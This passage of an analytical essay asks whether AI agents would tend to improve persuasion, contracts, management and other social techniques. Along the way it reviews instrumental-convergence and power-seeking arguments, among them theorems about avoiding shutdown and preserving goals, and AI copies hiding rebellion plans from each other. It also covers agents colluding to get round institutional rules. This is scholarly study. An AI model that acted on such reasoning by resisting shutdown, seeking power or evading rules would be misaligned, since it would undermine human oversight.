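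Groves and Radner found something similar in a larger model. A resource manager knows how much of a scarce material is available, and many enterprise managers each know their own production conditions. In one arrangement, the resource manager announces a price and each enterprise replies with the amount it would want at that price. This single exchange did just as well as having the enterprises send the resource manager everything they knew about their production. As the number of enterprises grew, the percentage lost by not telling everyone everything shrank towards zero. The proof assumes a quadratic relation between inputs and output, but it shows that prices can be useful even to managers with no selfish interests, because prices summarize a lot of information in a short message.

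In this model, no single price common to all enterprises made the best decisions the most profitable for each of them. Managers who cared only about profit would therefore need a special payment scheme to make those decisions, for example one with quantity discounts, while computers could follow the rule without one.

Copies of an AI may have ways of sharing information that people lack. Bostrom imagined software agents that swap memories and download skills until they are more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. They might need fewer reports, but they would still have to choose what to share. If a million copies each wrote one page a day, a copy that read everything would have to read a million pages a day. So techniques for summarizing information and dividing work would remain valuable to them.

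### Whether copies would keep the same goal

An AI's copies need fewer inspections and fines only as long as they want the same thing. Thompson reports a 2018 argument by Gans that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips may hold back from seizing every resource, because it may be unable to control the other AIs it would send to get them. Thompson himself assumes an AI strong enough to control them. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* that today's fleets of AI instances do not all work in harmony.

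Copies could also develop different goals for sensible reasons. Bostrom thought an agent might adopt promise-keeping to win trust, or delete a rarely relevant part of its final goals to save storage space. A copy that spent years bargaining with outsiders might make the first change, while one that spent years running a mine might make the second. Each change could serve the original goal at the time, but the two copies would still end up with different goals. Restoring every copy from a master version each night would prevent this, but it would also erase whatever the copy had learned that day and not yet passed on.

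An AI that doubted its copies would have to bring back some of the checks it had dropped. It might also want to restrict messages between them, since the channel that one copy uses to report an outbreak could also carry plans for a rebellion. But restricting messages would make the copies worse at their work.

The table below compares the five families of social techniques in three situations. The last column assumes that the copies have replaced human labour and still share a goal. If their goals drift apart, their situation becomes more like that in the first column.

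| Family | Many rivals | Humans hold key resources | Singleton made of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Useful for winning allies and customers, though rivals' efforts may cancel out | Very useful, because people decide whether to supply power, chips and labour | Little use beyond reporting evidence clearly |
| Contracts | Very useful where force is costly and each side can check the other's promises | Very useful until machines or force replace the other party | Almost no use |
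| Management practices | Useful within each rival's own organization | Useful for directing human workers as well as copies | Very useful for dividing work and passing on information, with little need for rewards or inspections |
| Institutional design | Useful for rules that rivals will follow out of self-interest | Useful if people accept rules that the AI proposes | Prices and similar signals still help to allocate resources, but need not motivate anyone |
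| Coordination mechanisms | Very useful for avoiding fights and arms races | Useful for getting many independent people to act together, though people could also use them to resist | Shared schedules and conventions remain useful, but bargaining does not |

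## The case against expecting a general drive

An agent can depend on people for nearly everything and still have no reason to get better at dealing with them. In the thousand-deal example, an agent with only 100 deals to make did best by keeping the old contract form, which is a social technique, rather than researching a better one. So even if nearly every agent would use social techniques, it doesn't follow that nearly every agent would try to improve them.

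Most published doubts about instrumental convergence concern resources and power. Some also apply to both using and improving social techniques, and others only to improving them.

### What it means to promote a goal

If you want to stay dry in the rain, you have a reason to open your umbrella because opening it promotes your goal, unless the umbrella is full of holes. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, accepts this link between reasons and promotion. But he thinks we should not believe that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal until someone explains what "promote" means. He says his argument also applies, with adjustments, to extreme power and influence. Philosophers have developed two main accounts of promotion, and he tests the claim about resources against both.

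On the probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline. Choosing that baseline is difficult. Suppose Artie has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it unless he does something. If the baseline is his chance of success when he does nothing, then doing nothing cannot promote his goal, because it cannot raise his chance above that baseline, even though it will get him the job.

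The chance of success just before the action doesn't work as a baseline either. Artie now wants tenure. There is an 88 per cent chance that he will publish regularly, which would give him a 95 per cent chance of tenure. There is a 10 per cent chance that he will publish sporadically, which would give him a 75 per cent chance, and a 2 per cent chance that he will publish nothing, which would give him a 0.1 per cent chance. Before he decides, his overall chance of tenure is therefore about 91 per cent. If he then publishes sporadically, it falls to 75 per cent. By this baseline, sporadic publication works against his goal, although it is far better than publishing nothing.

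Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, treat promotion as a comparison between two actions. For example, publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Sharadin thinks this solves the baseline problem and removes the cause for alarm in Bostrom's argument. Almost any agent would do better by seeking extreme resources than by seeking none, but that is dangerous only if the agent has to choose between those two. People could avoid that situation by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income. A reason to seek extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous in many more situations, but many goals provide no such reason. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

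On the fit-based account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. Someone who wants to count all the sand on a beach promotes that goal with each grain she counts, but becoming a millionaire doesn't by itself bring the world closer to what she wants. Sharadin concludes that, on this account, extreme resources promote a goal only if the goal involves them. The money might make a full count more likely, but that claim relies on the probabilistic account, which again requires naming an alternative for comparison.

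The same test applies to contract forms. Developing the new form saves the malaria agent 800 hours compared with keeping the old one, but loses it 5,200 hours compared with sending drones to most of the villages. Whether better contracts promote its goal therefore depends on what else it could do. Sharadin's objection only slightly weakens the claim that an agent would use social techniques, because using some technique rather than none helps any agent that needs something from others. It does more to weaken the claim that an agent would improve those techniques, because the alternative to a better technique is usually one that already works fairly well.

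Defenders of convergence can answer that some goals are never fully achieved. An agent that wants more decimals of pi can always use more computers, and its millionth deal for computing time matters as much as its first. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most superintelligent agents would have such open-ended goals. He also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not spend his time chasing them, and trying to get extreme resources can fail in worse ways than trying to get moderate ones.

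These are good answers to a claim about extreme acquisition, but they are weaker against a claim about small improvements to social techniques. Adding a contract clause that prevents a common dispute may take an hour and carry almost no risk, so an agent with many deals ahead of it has reason to add one. But this reason depends on the number of deals, so it isn't one that nearly all agents would share regardless of their goals.

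### Agents with random desires

Suppose that we know nothing about what an agent wants. Could we still predict what it would do? Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. He represents them as a function D that gives each way the world could turn out, W, a number for how well it satisfies her. Sia chooses the act A with the highest expected utility:

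EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) · D(W)

Here P_A(W) is the probability that W comes about if she does A, and the sum runs over all the worlds. The random draw meets three conditions: every world has the same expected score, a score is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it, and learning one world's score gives no information about another's.

Under these conditions, given any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If she can only research better contracts or keep using the old ones, there is a 50 per cent chance that she prefers each. When she has three or more options, some can be more likely than others to be the one she most prefers, though with three options each has at least a 25 per cent chance.

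To find out which options do better, Gallow also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for every world. Sia is then more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with one certain outcome is a single score, which could be very high or very low. The expected utility of an act with several possible outcomes is an average of their scores, and high and low scores partly cancel out, so the act is less likely to be either the best option or the worst. In Gallow's illustration, Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. These figures result if the first act has one certain outcome, the second has two equally likely outcomes and the third has four.

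This bias is small, and Gallow warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to choose either.

He finds two other biases. The first is that Sia tends to make choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose that there are five prizes, one on each of five days, and that the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has a one-in-five chance of being her favourite, so she has an 80 per cent chance of waiting. The second is that she tends to preserve her desires in many simple decisions. Suppose that she can either keep her present desires and choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that would make her choose the first prize. Keeping her desires leaves two possible results, and changing them leaves one. If all three results have the same distribution of scores,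 she keeps her desires two times out of three. Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the general claim behind this finding, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, resources or technology. Because the results of new technology are hard to predict, he thinks the bias against leaving things to chance gives some reason to expect Sia to avoid developing it.

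For social techniques, this mainly counts against expecting an agent to improve them. An agent that researches a new method of persuasion doesn't know what it will find, while one that uses a standard contract has a good idea of what will happen. Using a contract may even fit the bias Gallow found, since a signed agreement usually leaves less to chance than a handshake. The bias towards having more choices later could favour some techniques and count against others. An agent that learns to negotiate can make deals it would otherwise miss, but a promise it cannot break takes choices away.

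The weakest part of the model is the assumption that scores are independent. Under that assumption, learning that Sia loves a world with 1,000 mosquito nets gives no hint about whether she would like one with 1,001. Most goals that people can describe give similar scores to similar worlds. Someone who wants more nets will usually be pleased by one extra, and someone who wants fewer will be pleased by one less. Both could use a reliable way of getting village councils to agree, so it is easier to see how opposite goals could lead to the same technique when scores are related in this way.

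Gallow's result about later choices partly accounts for this, because an agent that can win a council's agreement can decide afterwards what to ask for. But Sia is also drawn to risky choices if they might lead to more choices. In one of Gallow's examples, she can end the game safely or play Russian roulette, which gives her a one-in-six chance of dying and another choice if she survives. Gallow shows that she is much more likely to play if she commits to a whole plan at the start. A long research project on negotiation could appeal to her for the same reason, but she might also avoid it because its outcome is uncertain. The model doesn't determine which bias would be stronger.

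Gallow also sets aside the possibility that training would give Sia desires close to the task she was trained for. If it did, a system trained to sell insurance would have much more use for persuasion than an agent with random desires. We could then expect it to improve its sales methods, but only because we knew its job.

### Counting the options

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show mathematically that agents with many different goals would keep their options open. Thorstad explains their result and argues that people have drawn too much from it. A small decision tree shows the basic idea:

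```
Start
├── Switch off
└── Stay on
    ├── Play chess
    └── Calculate pi
```

Suppose the three endings are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the agent, but we don't know which ending has which value. There are six ways to assign the values.

| Off | Chess | Pi | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
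| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of six cases because it leads to two endings, while switching off leads to one. If the agent could choose among 99 activities after staying on, switching off would be best in only one case in 100.

The theorem covers agents that move among a finite number of states and give less weight to later rewards. Suppose one move makes available a copy of everything that another does, possibly with the states relabelled, and the agent can reach these states only by making those moves. Then the first move is best under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second. Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as, roughly, the average value of the best the agent can do from there. In the small tree, this is 2 after switching off and about 2.67 after staying on. They conjecture that agents that care almost as much about the distant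 future as about the present would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad objects that neither the theorem nor the conjecture shows that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The theorem directly concerns how they would avoid being shut down and keep their options open. Under its definition, any agent that puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals is seeking power, including one that wants to save the whales. Concluding that an agent would disempower humanity also requires knowing what it wants and how far it would go to get it.

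He also argues that the result depends on how one counts options. Suppose, in a smaller version of an example he calls Dreamland, that instead of switching off, the agent can go to sleep forever and choose whether to count sheep, goats or cows. Three of the five endings now involve sleep, so going to sleep is best in 60 per cent of the possible arrangements. If counting endings predicts behaviour, people could make AI systems harmless by offering them enough ways to sleep. But if a sophisticated agent would realize that these options amount to much the same thing, counting endings doesn't predict much, which also undermines the original argument about switching off.

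Thorstad's third challenge is that we can learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its values. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more arrangements in which he commits a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. How likely he is to do so depends on how he came to have his values, which for an AI includes how people train it.

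The objection applies to any argument for using or improving social techniques that relies on counting options. An agent with ten versions of a sales pitch has ten options by one count, but only one if they all sell the same product to the same buyer. The objection doesn't affect the ordinary reason for using a contract, since an agent that needs zinc from a mine owner can see that a contract would help without counting its options. It is more serious for the claim that agents would keep developing techniques just to have more of them available.

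Tarsney was replying to Gallow and to an earlier paper, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He agrees that the existing theorems depend on special assumptions about agents' goals and the decisions they face, and he tries to do without most of them. His agents move through a finite decision tree and care only about the outcome at the end. He represents ignorance of their goals by giving each outcome a random utility. He assumes that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, and that no region of possible utility functions has probability zero. In this more general setting, he defines several kinds of power and shows that each is convergent to some degree.

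Suppose that one path lets an agent deal with sellers A, B and C, while another lets it deal only with A. If the agent gives up nothing to get onto the first path, that path cannot be worse for an agent like Tarsney's, whatever it wants, because it can still choose A. Learning to negotiate with B and C might put it on the first path. But if one technique would win over a thousand small customers and another would win over one government, which gives the agent more power may depend on what it is trying to do. Tarsney thought this ranking problem was less serious for agents close to absolute power. By the same reasoning, one would expect a very wide range of agents to want a technique that could make anybody agree to anything, but it is harder to say that about slightly better standard contract clauses.

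This reply doesn't answer Thorstad's point about training. Random utilities represent an observer's uncertainty and don't describe how an AI acquires its goals. Tarsney answers that if agents tend to seek power by default, it may be hard to be confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency. He is unsure how hard alignment will be. He also assumes that agents maximize expected utility, though he is sceptical of a common argument that sufficiently optimized agents must do so.

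### Using what others have built

Suppose an AI agent has to book a hall for a one-day conference. It can use the hall's standard contract, pay by bank transfer and leave any dispute to the courts. People spent centuries developing courts and banks, and the agent can use them for a small fee. If it spent a month designing a better contract, the conference would be over before it finished. Gallow gives an even simpler example, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology would only delay the delivery.

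Bostrom made a similar point about knowledge in the 2012 paper. If an agent's beliefs break the rules of probability, clever bettors can offer it a series of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. That gives the agent a reason to correct its beliefs if it expects to meet such people. If it never bets, it may be better off saving the effort. Buying a law firm's ready-made form saves effort in the same way. Information that will never change the agent's decisions is worth nothing to it unless it values knowledge for its own sake.

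In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a broader position that fits this objection. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect its economic effects to take decades to spread, and see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. If they are right, many AI systems will do limited jobs inside firms that already have contracts, managers and legal departments, and the people in those firms will decide whether to try a new way of negotiating.

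This objection applies only to improving social techniques, and an agent still has just as much reason to use them. The agent that books the hall relies on several, but it doesn't need to improve them because they already work.

However, a limited goal doesn't always keep an agent's activities limited. Bostrom imagines an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can repeatedly check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent will keep checking and acquire resources for more tests if it has nothing better to do and gives up nothing that matters by checking.

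The agent booking the hall could do the same. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure of the booking and each phone call removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first call raises its confidence by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If it doesn't count calls as a loss, it could keep calling as long as any doubt remained, and might even look for better ways to press the hall's manager to honour the booking. If it counts each call as a loss equal to 0.05 points, it stops after two. So the bounded task keeps the agent from seeking better techniques only if the agent counts its own effort as a loss or has a firm limit on that effort.

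Many limited tasks can also add up to a large one, as they did for the pi-calculating agents with a single owner. A company that runs the hall-booking agent for a million customers may have good reason to develop a better contract. It could assign the research to its own staff or to another AI. The AI would then be improving social techniques because the company asked it to, without having a general drive to do so. Either way, the company would have to judge how much more its contracts and sales methods could improve.

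## Do social techniques behave like technology?

The company with the hall-booking agent could look to history to judge how much its contracts and sales methods might still improve. People have improved seeds and engines for centuries, and an improvement that works on one farm or in one factory usually works in others. The argument that almost any capable agent would improve its social techniques depends on the assumption that those techniques behave in much the same way.

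Economists have tested in some detail whether management behaves like technology. They know less about the other families of social techniques, and some prefer not to call any of them technology.

### Where economists draw the line

In *What Makes an Economy Productive and Progressive?*, Nelson says that he and Bhaven Sampat call a recipe a physical technology and the way people divide and coordinate the work a social technology. A cake recipe, for example, lists the ingredients, equipment and steps. If several people bake the cake together, someone also has to decide who beats the eggs and how the person at the oven will know the batter is ready. Nelson and Sampat's definition of social technology also covers purposeful behaviour aimed at influencing what others do, so it includes a sales pitch as well as a shift rota.

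Other economists use narrower terms. Paul Romer divides useful ideas into technologies, for rearranging physical objects, and rules, for how people deal with one another. The economic historian Joel Mokyr limits "useful knowledge" to natural phenomena, leaving out the human mind and social institutions. *Mapping Social Technologies in the Cultural Commons* (Eggertsson, 2010) extends Mokyr's scheme to society and defines social technology as the applied knowledge people need to set up and maintain social systems.

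People respond to attempts to use what others have learned about them, whereas steel keeps the same properties when an engineer relies on them to build a bridge. This is a good reason to distinguish social knowledge from physical knowledge. *Knowledge and Economic Progress* (Eggertsson, 2008) gives the example of the Phillips curve, an apparently stable relationship between inflation and unemployment. It seemed to let governments lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, but the relationship disappeared when they tried to exploit it.

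Romer and Mokyr use narrower terms than Nelson, so adopting his term cannot settle whether social techniques behave like technology. Their usage doesn't show that social techniques fail to do so, either.

### Two models of management

Suppose two furniture workshops start recording how many pieces each joiner finishes per day. If this helps both workshops, the practice behaves like a technology, such as a better saw. But its value might depend on the workshop. It could help the one that makes identical chairs and harm the one that restores antiques by making the restorers rush.

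Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2016), in *Management as a Technology?*, turn these two possibilities into models. In the model they call management as a technology, a firm's revenue is

P·Y = A·K^a·L^b·M^c

P is the price of the firm's product and Y is its output. K and L are capital and labour, as before. M is the firm's stock of good management practices, and A covers everything else, including demand. The exponents a, b and c set how strongly revenue responds to each input. If c is 0.1, the value that Bloom and colleagues use for management, a firm that doubles M and changes nothing else raises its revenue by about 7 per cent. More M always raises revenue, but the increase may not cover the cost of improving management.

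In this model, a firm has to maintain its management practices as it maintains its machines. Bloom and colleagues estimate that management capital wears out at 12.9 per cent a year, compared with the 10 per cent they assume for physical capital. A firm that stopped investing in management would therefore have about half its management capital left after five years.

Their alternative model, management by design, replaces M^c with

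1 / (1 + θ·|M − M*|)

M* is the best level of M for the firm, and θ sets how much the firm loses by being above or below it. If M* is 3 and θ is 0.25, a firm that moves from 3 to 4 loses a fifth of its revenue, even if the change costs nothing. The paper gives promotion by seniority as an example of a practice whose value might depend on the industry. Promoting by seniority ignores ability, but it also gives employees less reason to spend time currying favour with whoever decides on promotions.

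To compare the models, the researchers used a telephone survey of plant managers at 11,383 manufacturing firms in 34 countries between 2004 and 2014. The interviewers asked open questions, such as how the manager kept track of production, and scored 18 practices from 1 to 5. They did not tell the managers about the scoring and knew nothing about the firm's performance. The scores are noisy. When a second interviewer spoke to a second plant manager at 222 of the firms, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.51. The scoring grid also came from a consulting firm, so it began as the consultants' opinion of good management.

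Firms that scored one standard deviation higher produced about 37 per cent more per worker, or about 16 per cent more after the researchers allowed for capital and other differences. They were also larger, more profitable and less likely to go bankrupt. Performance kept rising with the score, whereas the design model predicted a peak in the middle. Scores were higher where competition was stronger, partly because well-managed firms gained a larger share of the market. Plants owned by foreign multinationals scored well in almost every country, which suggests that firms can take good practices abroad.

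Some results favour the design model. Industries that use a lot of machinery scored relatively well on monitoring and targets, while those that do a lot of research scored relatively well on hiring, promoting and rewarding people. One would expect this if firms choose practices to suit their work. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their design model is extremely simple and that a mixture of the two models might fit the data better. So fit may still matter a good deal, even though the survey counts against the idea that management is only a matter of fit.

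The paper's best-known estimate is that management accounts for about 30 per cent of the difference in total factor productivity between the United States and other countries. The calculation assumes that raising management by one standard deviation raises productivity by 10 per cent. Greece, for example, scored 1.3 standard deviations below the United States, so matching the US level would raise its productivity by 13 per cent, about a third of the 37.5 per cent gap. The share of the gap that management accounts for ranges from about 6 per cent for Zambia to 52 per cent for France. Within countries, management accounts for about 28 per cent of the gap between high- and low-productivity firms in the United States, and 19 per cent on average across other countries with suitable data.

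All these shares would be half as large if one standard deviation raised productivity by 5 per cent. The productivity figures are also mostly based on revenue, so a firm that charges more for the same product looks more productive.

### A trial in Indian weaving plants

The assumed 10 per cent comes largely from an experiment described in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom and four other economists. They worked with 17 textile firms near Mumbai, which had 28 plants. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in 14 of the plants and then four months helping them introduce better practices. Six control plants received only the diagnosis. The consultants recommended 38 practices, mostly simple ones such as recording defects, keeping track of stock and servicing looms before they broke down.

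In the first year, productivity in the plants that received the full advice rose by 17 per cent compared with the control plants. Because the economists assigned the firms at random, the difference is unlikely to reflect better firms choosing better management, though 17 firms in one industry is a small sample. The firms seem not to have adopted these practices earlier mainly because they didn't know about them or didn't believe they would help. So even agents with a strong interest in profit may leave useful social techniques unused. An AI that knew the research on management could have recommended many of these practices without inventing anything.

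When the economists returned about eight years after the trial, the plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted, but they still used considerably more of them than the control plants did. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. According to Bloom and colleagues, the most important reason for the decline was plant managers leaving.

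Good management in these plants depended on particular people more than a machine does, since a machine keeps working after the person who bought it resigns. If the manager were a program, it would not resign, and its owner could keep a copy. But the owner might replace it with a newer model that was never given the reasons the plant recorded its defects.

### An auction that economists designed

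Managers can change practices within their own firm, but the designer of an institution has to work with people who pursue their own interests. Alvin Roth's *The Economist as Engineer* (2002) argues that economists can nevertheless design some institutions much as engineers design bridges. One of his examples is the US sale of radio frequency licences, which began in 1994.

Suppose a telephone company wants licences for two neighbouring regions, and neither is worth much to it without the other. If the government sells them one after the other, the company has to bid for the first without knowing whether it will get the second. Economists working on a licence auction proposed selling many licences at once, in rounds, with bidding open on all of them until nobody wanted to raise any bid. The company could then follow both prices and bid on other licences instead if one rose too high.

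But this gave every bidder a reason to wait and see what the others would do, so the designers added an activity rule. A bidder that did too little in the early rounds lost some of its right to bid later. Experimenters also tested small versions of the auction in a laboratory. Roth argues more generally that theory suggests the outline of a design, but the details need experiments and computer simulations.

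Even so, some bidders used the last digits of their bids to tell rivals which licences to leave alone, and the government later revised the rules to limit the amounts they could bid. The designers also had an unusual advantage, because the government controlled the licences and anyone who wanted one had to accept its rules. An AI that proposed an auction for something it didn't control would first have to get the owners to agree.

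### Corn, vaccines, quality circles and divisions

Nelson argues in *Physical and Social Technologies, and Their Evolution* that social technologies generally improve more slowly and less reliably than physical ones. In his account, technology evolves because people try many methods, keep the ones that work well and build on them. This requires people to reproduce a method closely and tell whether it works better than the alternatives. Improvement is much faster if they can also test a method before relying on it. He supports the argument with examples of two physical technologies and two social ones.

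Hybrid corn went on sale in the United States in the 1920s, and by the 1950s nearly every corn farmer used it. "Better" clearly meant more profitable to grow. Farmers could see the results on test plots, and a farmer who liked the look of a neighbour's crop could buy the same seed and grow it in the same way.

Polio vaccines had an equally clear purpose, to prevent the disease without harmful side effects. In 1949, scientists identified the three viruses that cause it. Jonas Salk's vaccine, which used killed virus, did well in large double-blind trials. Albert Sabin's later oral vaccine used weakened live virus. It was just as safe in tests and probably gave longer protection, so most countries soon switched to it.

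The record of quality circles is much less clear. These are small groups of workers who meet regularly to look for ways to improve a product. American firms took them up in the early 1980s as they tried to learn from successful Japanese competitors. But firms meant different things by the term, and people disagreed about whether to judge the circles by defects, profits or how involved workers felt. Almost all the statistical studies found no significant effect, and interest faded after the mid-1980s. Some scholars think the circles still helped prepare the way for later improvements.

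The multidivisional firm, which Nelson calls the M-form, arose in the early twentieth century. Before then, large companies had a single department for each function, such as production or marketing, and each department had to deal with a growing range of products. In the M-form, each division had its own departments and looked after a few products or markets, while top management monitored the divisions. It became the standard form for large, diversified companies. But nobody could run a controlled trial of it, and its details varied between companies and changed over time within them. Nelson knew of no serious research showing that the M-form had become significantly more efficient over 20 or 50 years.

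Nelson chose his four cases himself, so they cannot establish a general rule. He acknowledges that no direct comparison is possible because nobody knows how to measure the effect of better quality management. Eggertsson also thinks that useful knowledge about society has grown more slowly than useful knowledge about nature, but calls this an educated guess. Nelson notes that some physical technologies improve slowly too, such as treatments for breast and prostate cancer, because it takes years to find out whether a new one saves lives. Slow feedback can hold back either kind of technology, though it seems to be more common with social ones.

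The economist Vernon Ruttan was more hopeful. As Nelson reports, Ruttan argued that societies can reform their institutions deliberately and pointed to agricultural experiment stations, whose benefits are well documented. Such stations helped to develop hybrid corn, so one of Nelson's examples of successful physical technology depended on a successful social technology. Nelson replied that people had to find station designs that worked by trial and error. The Indian trial, which came after both of Nelson's essays, shows that researchers can sometimes test management practices about as rigorously as they test seeds.

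Hybrid corn also weakens the contrast between technology and design. Seed that grew well in one region often did badly in another, so corn too had to fit its surroundings. But breeders had a reliable procedure for adapting it and soon produced hybrids for many regions. A social technique whose best form varies from place to place could improve in the same way if people had an equally reliable procedure for adapting it.

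### Would the same obstacles hold back AI agents?

Nelson was writing about human organizations, but AI agents differ from people in ways that might help meet each of his conditions. For example, they can be copied exactly.

Eggertsson distinguishes coded knowledge, which people can store in books, from tacit knowledge, which exists only in someone's mind and is lost when that person dies unless they pass it on. Copying an AI negotiator would reproduce both kinds, as with Patel's copied managers.

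It wouldn't reproduce the people with whom the negotiator deals, however. Eggertsson writes a firm's production as

Y = f_Ψ(A_p, A_s; X_p, X_s)

A_p and A_s stand for physical and social technologies. X_p stands for the labour, capital and other inputs used to make things, and X_s for those used to deal with others. Ψ is the surrounding society, including its laws, beliefs and expectations. A firm that opens a factory abroad can ship the machines and hire engineers who understand them. It can also copy its rules and forms of organization, but the courts and ideas of what is fair will be different there. Eggertsson thinks rules and forms of organization transfer best between similar societies, such as the Nordic countries.

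An AI that makes a contract with a village council can therefore copy its own side of the deal exactly in the next village and still get a different result. When it works with its own copies, Ψ consists largely of other copies, which it can also reproduce, so the obstacle is much smaller for an AI's internal organization than for its dealings with outsiders.

People lacked clear criteria for judging quality circles because they disagreed about what the circles were for. An agent with one final goal would know what it was trying to achieve, though an AI that works for a company may inherit the company's disagreements. Either way, it would still have to measure a technique's effects. Suppose a new clause would cut the share of deals that end in a dispute from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. By a standard calculation, an agent would have to try each version on about 2,300 deals to have an 80 per cent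 chance of detecting the difference. The malaria agent has only 1,000 deals to make, so it would probably never find out. A company whose copies made a million deals a year could make enough in two days, but it would still have to wait to see which ones ended in a dispute.

AI agents might make the largest difference to how well social techniques can be tested outside real use. Nelson thought that people have to learn almost everything about social technologies by using them, because a practice that works in an experiment may fail in a real organization. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes experiments that give matched populations of AI agents the same models, tasks and resources, and change only the rules they work under. Such experiments would be nearly impossible with human societies.

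His main example is scientific publishing. Agents in one population could submit papers freely and choose whether to review other agents' papers, while agents in another would have to earn credits by reviewing before they could submit. Researchers could test both reviewing rules with two ways of choosing editors, for four combinations in all, to see whether a reviewing rule works well only with a certain way of choosing editors. They could plant known errors in papers and count how many each population finds. They would separately check whether the agents kept to their assigned objectives and avoided unauthorized coordination, since a rule could make a population both more productive and harder to control.

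Törnberg describes a proposal and reports no results. He designed and runs MoltJournal, the experimental journal he uses to illustrate it. He warns that principles drawn from human institutions may not carry over to AI agents, which people can copy, replace or reconfigure. Agents may also develop informal practices that get round the rules, such as trading favourable reviews for credits. An experiment can show whether agents keep to an objective, but not whether the objective is legitimate.

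In the other direction, a rule that works well among AI agents could fail among people, who get tired, resent being watched and talk to their friends. Even results about AI agents may be less certain than they look. Törnberg notes that agents built on the same model may share the same errors, so agreement among a thousand of them may provide little independent evidence. Such tests would help an AI most with rules for organizing agents like those tested.

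### How the five families compare

The case that social techniques behave like technology is strongest for management practices. They raise productivity on average in many countries, a randomized trial in Indian plants supports the effect, and multinationals seem able to take them abroad. But the best practice depends partly on the work, and firms lose good practices unless they maintain them. A team of AI copies would copy and test practices more easily than the Indian plants did, so its management techniques could improve more like a physical technology.

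Contracts, like hybrid corn, have to be adapted to local conditions. Anyone can copy the text, but how well it works depends on local courts, customs and what the other side expects. An agent that makes deals in many places could develop a reliable way to adapt its standard contract to each one. Contracts between programs that can verify each other's code would depend less on local custom.

Institutional design behaves like engineering when the problem is narrow and the designer can require people to follow the rules, as in the spectrum auctions. The record is much worse for institutions that govern whole economies. Eggertsson cites the return to the gold standard between the world wars, which failed disastrously even though the people responsible apparently expected it to work. Experiments like Törnberg's could improve the rules for populations of AI agents and still be of little help in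 designing rules for a country.

The hard part of a coordination mechanism is often getting people to adopt it. A shared calendar is easy to copy and test, but it's of little use to someone whose colleagues all use another one. A single agent can improve the mechanism its own copies use whenever it likes, but independent parties may stick with the one everybody already uses, even if another is better.

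Persuasion is the hardest case, though it meets Nelson's conditions surprisingly well. A charity can test two versions of an appeal, copy both exactly, and know within weeks which did better, and an AI could test thousands. But Nelson also wanted the measure of success to stay steady over time, and readers who have seen a hundred emotional appeals may ignore the next one.

How much this matters depends on how quickly a technique wears out. Suppose a sales pitch, like the new contract form, takes 200 hours to develop and saves an hour on the first deal. If the saving never shrank, the agent would recover those 200 hours after 200 deals. If the saving shrinks by 0.1 per cent with each deal, recovering them takes about 223 deals. If it shrinks by 1 per cent, the total saving can never exceed 100 hours, so the agent never recovers the development time.

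Persuasion techniques can count as technology even though they become less effective with use. Insecticides also become less effective as insects develop resistance, and chemists keep inventing new ones. But an agent would have to keep replacing its techniques, and might never get far ahead of the people it was trying to persuade.

Some persuasion gets stronger with use. Test plots persuaded farmers to try hybrid corn, and each farmer who did well with it gave the neighbours another reason to buy the seed. Farmers could understand exactly how the test plots persuaded them and still have good reason to plant the corn. A salesman who falsely tells every customer that only one item is left depends on them not talking to each other. An agent that expects to deal with the same people for a long time therefore has more reason to get better at presenting good evidence than at tricking them, provided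 that the evidence supports its case.

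## Do AI agents develop social techniques without being told to?

An AI system that tests thousands of appeals for a charity gets better at persuading donors because the charity asked it to, and it might not do so on its own.

The evidence falls into three kinds, depending on how much people did beforehand. In some studies, people ask a system to design a set of rules or a way of organizing a team, which tests its ability. In others, researchers give agents tools such as votes and payments but suggest no strategy, which tests whether agents will use social techniques when they have the means. Only agents that develop techniques on their own provide direct evidence of a drive to do so, and even then researchers have to work out why they did it.

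### Designing rules and teams on request

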